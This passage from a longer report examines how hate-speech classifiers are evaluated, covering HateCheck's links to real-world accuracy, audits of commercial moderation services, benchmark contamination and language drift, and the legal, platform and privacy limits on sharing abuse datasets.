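The classifier trained on invented adversarial text did best on HateCheck, but it did clearly worse than Perspective on real tweets. The classifier that did worst on HateCheck also did worst on the real tweets. The order of the others is less certain because the English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets.

*Hatevolution* reports a similar pattern. The adversarial rounds that greatly raised the HateCheck score of Vidgen and colleagues' classifier did not improve its macro-F1 on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, which was 60% after the first round and 59% after the fourth.

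HateCheck separated poor models from decent ones quite well. The scores in the paper's own tables give a correlation of about +0.70 between the rankings of 20 models on HateCheck and on the Reddit posts. The paper reports this correlation as −0.27, with an interval that includes zero, which would make HateCheck useless for choosing a model, but that figure appears to be a mistake.

HateCheck was much less useful for choosing among the decent models. Of the nine that scored above 70% on it, the top three came sixth, seventh and eighth on Reddit. All three had been trained on the adversarial rounds, which target many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck.

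### What the results mean for moderators

A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete posts can still help people find them. The share of all posts that moderators must read is

share to read = recall × prevalence / precision

If 0.7% of posts are hateful and a classifier catches 80% of them at 5% precision, people have to read about 11% of all posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that people would have to read at least 10% of a day's tweets, or 5.1 million in English alone, to catch more than 80% of hateful ones. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of hateful tweets in most languages and countries.

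The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues is somewhat more optimistic. It again found that detectors could not classify hate reliably, but they ranked posts well enough for people to find hate by reviewing those at the top. In their simulation, current staffing reduced exposure to hate only a little, but much larger reductions would cost far less than the fines platforms could face. A test that reports only right and wrong labels would not show whether a classifier is useful for this kind of review, because it ignores how the classifier ranks posts.

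The classifiers in HateDay date from 2024 or earlier. The best current models would very likely do better, but their HateCheck scores don't show by how much.

### Commercial services

Many websites buy moderation from a technology company, and outsiders can usually test such a service only by sending it texts. In 2024, *Lost in Moderation* tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes Perspective, by sending about five million queries based on four datasets. Two of them give a good idea of the results: Civil Comments, which has long and mostly explicit comments, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on implied stereotypes.

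| Service | Explicit: harmless flagged | Explicit: hateful missed | Implied: harmless flagged | Implied: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implied hate. Google missed the least hate in both datasets, but only because it flagged more than half of the harmless texts. On ToxiGen, the collection of model-written statements, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful.

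Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen partly because of the cut-off the researchers used. Given one hateful and one harmless text chosen at random, it scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower cut-off would have caught much more hate, but it would also have raised the false-alarm rate above 1.2%. Most of the companies gave customers little advice on choosing a cut-off.

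The source of the test data matters too. Jigsaw reports ranking scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit found a score of 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw also published, but scores between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

About half of the texts in these datasets, or somewhat more, are hateful, so a service's precision on them is far higher than it would be in real use. The error rates can still be used in the prevalence calculation. At 1% prevalence, Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments would give a precision of about 20%, compared with under 2% for its rates on HateCheck. Neither figure measures precision in real use, but the difference shows how much an estimate depends on which harmless texts a dataset includes.

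The audit also helps explain some of the false alarms. The researchers swapped the names of minority groups for those of majority groups without changing the rest of the sentence. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score for every service. In one of the datasets, drawn from real posts, 85% of sentences with a neutral word for a minority group were labelled hateful. A classifier trained on such data can learn the same kind of shortcut as one trained on the football tweets.

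### Training on the test

Once a test is public, developers can improve their scores by training on it or on similar text. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, examined what a classifier learns this way. They trained BERT on HateCheck cases, in some experiments after first training it on real tweets, and held back different parts of HateCheck for testing:

- When they held back random cases, accuracy rose greatly. Many of these cases came from the same templates as the training cases.
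- When they held back one of the seven groups, accuracy on that group also rose, because the classifier had seen the same sentences about other groups.
- When they held back one of the 29 tests, accuracy on it rose, but less.
- When they held back a whole class of related tests, such as both negation tests, accuracy did not improve. It fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

The classifier had therefore learned to handle the kinds of sentence it was trained on, but little of what it learned helped with other kinds. Its F1 on real tweets also fell significantly.

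One of the classifier's new mistakes shows how this can happen. Someone on Twitter asked for a scholarship, typing a space after every letter. Before training on HateCheck, the classifier gave this message a 98% chance of being harmless, and afterwards only 1%. All five of HateCheck's spelling tests contain only hateful cases, so the classifier had probably learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of hate. Including a few harmless misspelt sentences in HateCheck would have discouraged this and improved the test.

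A developer who adds negation examples to the training data after a poor negation score should expect that score to rise, whether or not the classifier has improved in general. Holding back a whole class of tests until the end gives a fairer check.

### Copies and near-copies in training data

A test may also end up in a language model's training data by accident, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet. One way to check is to look for long runs of words that occur in both the test and the training data. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), the developers of GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words. A check of that length would miss most of HateCheck, whose cases average nine words.

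Matching shorter runs would find more copies but also more coincidences, since many people have written "I hate" followed by the name of a group. The method misses rephrased copies and requires access to all the training data, which outsiders rarely have. Researchers have tried to detect contamination without that data, for example by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's original order than to a shuffled one. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that such methods are inaccurate.

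Writing new cases is often easier than looking for old ones. A team can keep some of its cases private, or write 20 fresh sentences for each ability and compare the scores with those on the public sentences. If a model gets 98% on the public sentences and 85% on the fresh ones, it may have memorised the public ones. The fresh sentences could also be harder, so the team should also test models that predate the public test on both sets.

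### When the language changes

A test also gets worse as language changes. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, collected 19 English words that have gained a hateful or derogatory meaning while keeping a harmless one. "Snowflake", for example, can mean an ice crystal or be used as an insult. An old test may contain such a word only in its harmless sense, so a classifier can pass without detecting the insult. Franzese and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which classifiers' macro-F1 fell by more than 10% to 15% on data from a different period.

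Changes in F1 over time can be misleading, however, if prevalence also changes. When a smaller share of posts is hateful, F1 falls even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. In *Hatevolution*, GPT-4o's F1 for hateful Reddit posts fell from 76% in 2017 to 60% in 2022, and the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. That share can be worked out from the scores of a small model that labelled every post harmless. GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarms rose from about 31% to 36% of harmless posts. Most of the decline in F1 therefore came from the smaller share of hateful posts and is not evidence that the language changed.

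The same paper tested new words more directly by putting them into 341 Reddit sentences in place of older words with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the swap. It is unclear how many of these changes happened because the words were new, since the researchers didn't try replacing the old words with ordinary synonyms.

Test writers can keep a test current for longer by dating each case, reviewing the labels every year or so, and adding cases that use new words in both harmful and harmless ways. They should also keep the old cases, so that readers don't mistake a change in the test for a change in the classifier.

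### How to report the results

A useful report lets readers see the weaknesses and work out what they might mean for their own platform. It needs these parts:

1. The classifier's version, the date, the cut-off or instructions, and the definition of abuse. The developer should fix the cut-off before looking at the test results.
2. The score on each functional test, with the number of cases and the number of different sentences behind them.
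3. Results for abusive and harmless cases separately, next to each other for related tests.
4. Pair consistency for each kind of edit, together with the product of the accuracies on the originals and on the edits.
5. A 95% interval for each score, calculated by resampling whole templates. For contrast pairs, both texts should stay together.
6. The results of rereading a sample of the mistakes, including how many were due to a wrong label or a different definition.
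7. Any training data that resembles the test, and the scores on cases or classes that the developer held back.
8. Results on a representative sample of authentic messages, with the prevalence of abuse in that sample.

For Perspective's negation results, the second and third parts might read, "Perspective flagged 135 of 140 hateful cases (96%) and 128 of 133 harmless cases (96%). The cases consist of about 20 sentences of each kind, repeated for seven groups."

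The product in the fourth part is the consistency we would expect if mistakes on the two texts were unrelated. Consistency far below the product suggests that the classifier tends to give both texts the same label. The comparison may add little for strong models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, consistency was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product, so the two accuracies already contained nearly all the information.

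The authentic sample takes the most work. If 1% of posts are abusive, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 1,980 harmless ones, enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about half a percentage point. But it contains only about 20 abusive posts, too few to estimate recall well. Finding 100 abusive posts would mean labelling about 10,000 posts.

Precision is easier to measure, because people can label a random sample of the posts the classifier flags. With 200 posts, the margin of error is at most 7 percentage points. To estimate how much abuse the classifier misses, a team can also label unflagged posts, sampling more heavily from those just below the cut-off and correcting for the oversampling in the calculation. The sample still needs some posts with very low scores, because the classifier may give abusive posts very low scores too.

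There may be no authentic sample of private chats. In that case, the report should state this and give the expected precision for several plausible false-alarm rates and levels of prevalence, instead of a single figure from the synthetic test.

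## Releasing the data

Other researchers can check a classifier's scores properly only if they can get the data behind them. Authentic abusive posts are often difficult to share because platform rules, privacy law and concern for the people in the posts limit what a team can publish. Synthetic text avoids some of these limits.

Vidgen and Derczynski argue for sharing data partly on grounds of fairness, because researchers at poorer institutions and charities can contribute little without it. Sharing can also lead to findings the original team never planned. Binns and colleagues, for example, used the annotator details in a public set of Wikipedia comments to study how people's backgrounds affect the labels they give.

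### Why authentic abuse is hard to share

Twitter, now X, supplied more of the field's data than any other platform. Under X's *Developer Policy*, a downloadable dataset may generally contain only post IDs, and anyone who wants the text must download it again from X. X describes the exceptions for small amounts inconsistently. The policy lets developers give each user up to 500 full posts a day, while X's *Restricted use cases* sets the limit at 50,000 per recipient. X also states there that nobody should make these posts publicly available.

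A post's ID is useless once the post is gone. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset of replies to hate speech lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. TikTok has the same problem. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report that between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts they tracked became inaccessible within weeks, often for breaking the platform's rules. A team that saved the text of posts from X can't simply keep it, because X requires developers to delete stored posts that disappear from the platform.

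These losses also change what a test measures, because abusive posts disappear more often than harmless ones. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 abusive posts and 7,000 harmless ones, and 60% of the abusive posts and 20% of the harmless ones vanish. The abusive share falls from 30% to 18%. If a classifier catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, its precision would fall from 89% to 79% even if those rates stayed the same. In practice the rates would probably change too, since moderators tend to remove the most overt abuse and leave the subtler cases.

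Releasing posts can also threaten the privacy of the people who wrote them and the people they target. Most researchers don't ask the writers for consent, and rely on the posts being public or nearly so. Removing usernames helps only a little, because searching for an unusual phrase may lead back to the writer. European privacy law covers text that can be traced to a person even if it contains no name. A harassing post may include the target's address or a false rumour about them, and a public dataset would keep it in circulation after the platform had removed it.

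X also forbids developers to infer a user's ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation from posts. The rule is sensible, but it makes reclaimed slurs hard to label, because the right label depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group the slur targets. Synthetic messages avoid this problem because their writers decide who is speaking.

### Access to platforms in 2026

Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X later sold access through two flat-rate plans, at $200 and $5,000 a month. It has since introduced pay-per-use charges (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In July 2026 X charged half a cent for each post downloaded, and by November it had capped pay-per-use accounts at 3 million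 posts a month.

At that price, the 540,000 tweets labelled for Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study would cost $2,700. Three labels for each tweet, at the 6 cents per label that Samory and colleagues paid, would cost about $97,000. Buying posts is therefore a minor expense for a labelled dataset, and the terms matter more. On a plain reading of its policy, X requires researchers to get written permission before they publish findings about content that breaks its rules, which would include a lot of hate speech.

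Researchers can also use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to provide data for research on "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains the two routes: Article 40(12) for public data and Article 40(4) for non-public data, such as moderation records. These records might show some of the abuse that platforms remove before researchers can collect it. Reddit, the source of relatively few abuse datasets, joined the list of very large platforms in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

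The non-public route has been slow. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Applicants need an academic post, no commercial interests and strict data security, and must apply separately for each platform. They also have to guess what data a platform holds before they can ask for it. The legal meaning of "systemic risk" is also uncertain, as Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues point out in *The Great Data Standoff*. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) advise other applicants in *If at first you don’t succeed*, based on their own rejected request.

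Researchers' access to public posts has improved, mostly under legal pressure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures in researchers' access. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one group, Democracy Reporting International, access without quotas until the end of June (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) reports that X has until about mid-January 2027 to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them by contract to scrape it (collect it from the site with their own software). The Commission accepted the plan although the EU's Board for Digital Services had judged it insufficient.

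However, access doesn't include a right to publish the data. X forbids researchers who get posts under Article 40 from sharing them, or anything derived from them, with anyone outside the approved application, except regulators or where the law requires it. A team may therefore be able to study real abuse but not to release a dataset of it.

Such a team could still help people who write synthetic data by publishing how often each type of abuse occurs, along with statistics on message length and spelling. The writers could use these figures to set quotas. Aggregate figures like these identify nobody, but the team would need to check that the platform's terms allow it to publish them.

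The figures would be only as reliable as the data the platform supplies. Bekavac and Palmieri compared what their test accounts saw on Instagram with what Meta's research tool returned. The tool's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts.

### Why easy sharing and authenticity conflict

Most of these obstacles exist because a real person posted the message. The platform's terms apply because that person used its service, and privacy law applies because the text may identify them. The post can disappear if they delete it or the platform suspends their account.

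The same person also makes the message authentic. They wanted something when they wrote it, had a particular reader or audience in mind, and risked a reply or a ban. A text with no real user, event or conversation behind it is easy to share, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence of how people behave.

The conflict is sharper for some kinds of realism than for others. A common claim about [group] doesn't identify any particular person, so the specialists who wrote *CONAN* could express it in their own words without exposing anyone. How often people make the claim isn't private either. Distinctive wording and shared history are much harder to keep because they could identify someone.

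Role-play partly avoids the conflict because it gives researchers some realistic interaction without exposing a real victim. The Italian and French pupils' reactions to each other were real, but the victim and the event were invented. The pupils and their parents had also agreed to take part, unlike most people whose tweets end up in a dataset.

In exchange, the researchers take on obligations to the pupils. Classmates may recognise each other from a nickname or a favourite phrase even after names are removed. A pupil who wrote convincing insults at 13 may not want them online as an adult. The consent form should ask separately about playing the game and publishing the chats, and explain that nobody can recall copies once they are public. Researchers could also give pupils a few weeks to read the edited chats and withdraw their own messages.

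Text adapted from real posts is a harder case. A label-flipping edit may change only two or three words and leave the rest of the post intact, including any names or unusual phrases. X also counts "derivative works" of posts as X content, so its sharing rules may well apply to the edited version.

Contrast pairs built on real posts also break when a post is deleted, if the team published its edits in full but only the IDs of the originals. Nobody can then calculate pair consistency for the whole set, and the surviving pairs may be easier or harder than the lost ones.

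Looser adaptation is safer but less faithful to the original. Vidgen and colleagues required annotators who worked from real hate to make at least one substantial change, but that may not be enough to hide the source. A team can test this by searching for the most unusual phrase in each entry before release. It could also ask writers to note the idea, close the page and write a new message from memory.

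### Generated text and the risk of misuse

A language model's output can also contain traces of real people. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and they may copy parts of real posts they are given as examples. Johansson and colleagues warn that synthetic data does not protect privacy by default, and that leaks are especially hard to measure in text. Two passages can convey the same information in different words, so a search for exact copies would miss a reworded account of something humiliating that happened to a real teenager.

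Johansson and colleagues suggest combining synthetic data with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. The same trade-off remains, because more noise gives better protection but usually makes the data less like the original.

Some model providers' terms also prohibit hateful output or the use of output to train competing models, so a team should check the terms before generating anything and keep a dated copy. X's terms also ban developers from using its posts to train or fine-tune foundation models, except for X's own model, Grok. This appears to rule out fine-tuning a large model on tweets to make the insults it generates more realistic.

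Abusive text can also do harm whatever its origin, since people can post an invented insult as easily as a real one. The risk of releasing a dataset depends on how much it helps someone who wants to cause harm. Language models produce abusive text so easily that withholding ordinary insults such as "I hate [group]" achieves little. A list of messages that fooled a particular moderation system is harder to obtain and shows people how to get past it, so it deserves more protection, at least until the developers have fixed the weakness.

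Vidgen and Derczynski describe the case of Jihadology, a website that collected Islamist propaganda for researchers. In 2019 British counter-terrorism officials tried to shut it down because they feared it might help people radicalise themselves. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism then helped the site build a secure area for approved researchers. This kept the material available, but few dataset makers could afford a custom system like this.

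### Open, restricted and withheld data

HateCheck is fully open. The *Dataset Card for HateCheck* gives its licence as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and use the cases, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Anyone can therefore check doubtful labels or repeat a published test. But the licence can't be withdrawn from people who already have the data, and it doesn't stop developers from training on the test cases. Open release suits mild sentences written by adults who agreed to it, but it is a poor choice for pupils' chats.

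The alternative is to give access on request to researchers who accept conditions, such as not reposting the text, not trying to identify the writers, and deleting messages if a participant withdraws. This suits role-play and adversarial text, though it relies on people keeping their promises. Somebody also has to answer requests for years afterwards. Access may stop if that person leaves, or become unfair if they favour applicants from famous universities.

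Vidgen and Derczynski thought the most promising solution was a data trust, an institution that approves researchers once and then gives them access to many datasets, with stricter rules for the sensitive ones. They expected a trust to be expensive, so in the meantime they launched hatespeechdata.com, a catalogue of already public datasets.

A team can also withhold part of a test and score classifiers on it privately, which helps keep those cases out of models' training data. The team should withhold whole templates and keep both texts of a contrast pair together, so that no close copies of the withheld cases are public. But testing a commercial service usually means sending it the texts, so the team needs an agreement that the company will not store them or train on them.

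Withholding test cases also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Outsiders can spot the faulty cases in GPT-HateCheck only because they can read them. If a withheld test contained such cases, a classifier could lose points for correct answers and its developers would have no way to show it. The team can reduce this problem by publishing examples of every kind of case, letting a few outside researchers inspect the rest, and releasing the withheld part once a new test replaces it.

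### What the documentation must include

Poor documentation can make even an open dataset hard to use. Of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 27 came without annotation guidelines and another 20 came with only a brief summary of them. For synthetic text, the instructions to writers matter just as much, because a rule such as the Italian pupils' limit on swearing affects what people write.

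The documentation should include:

- who wrote the text, what experience they had, what instructions they received, and an anonymous ID for the writer of each entry
- whether each text came from memory, a list of typical claims, a real post or other synthetic text, and how much the writer changed
- for generated text, the model, its version, the date and any examples it received (a team may need to keep the exact instructions private to prevent misuse)
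- the links between each original and its edits, and between each case and its template
- every annotator's label under an anonymous ID, together with the guidelines and the final gold label
- who checked the realism of the text, what they compared it with and what they found, or a plain statement that nobody checked
- the definition of abuse, the intended use, and uses that the team advises against

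HateCheck's main file is a good model for recording links between cases. For many harmless cases, it gives the ID of the contrasting hateful case, and it records the template behind every case. Other researchers can use these columns to calculate pair consistency and to resample whole templates when they estimate the margin of error.

Publishing details about writers and annotators can compromise their privacy. Vidgen and Derczynski list age, ethnicity, religion, gender and sexual orientation among the relevant facts about annotators. In a group of a dozen people, two or three of these may be enough to identify someone. A small team should therefore publish such details only as totals for the whole group, leave out any category with one or two people in it, and attach only a random ID to each label.

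Someone outside the team should read the documentation before release. HateCheck's card lists 19 tests of hateful content and 11 of harmless content, but gives the total as 29. The first number should be 18.
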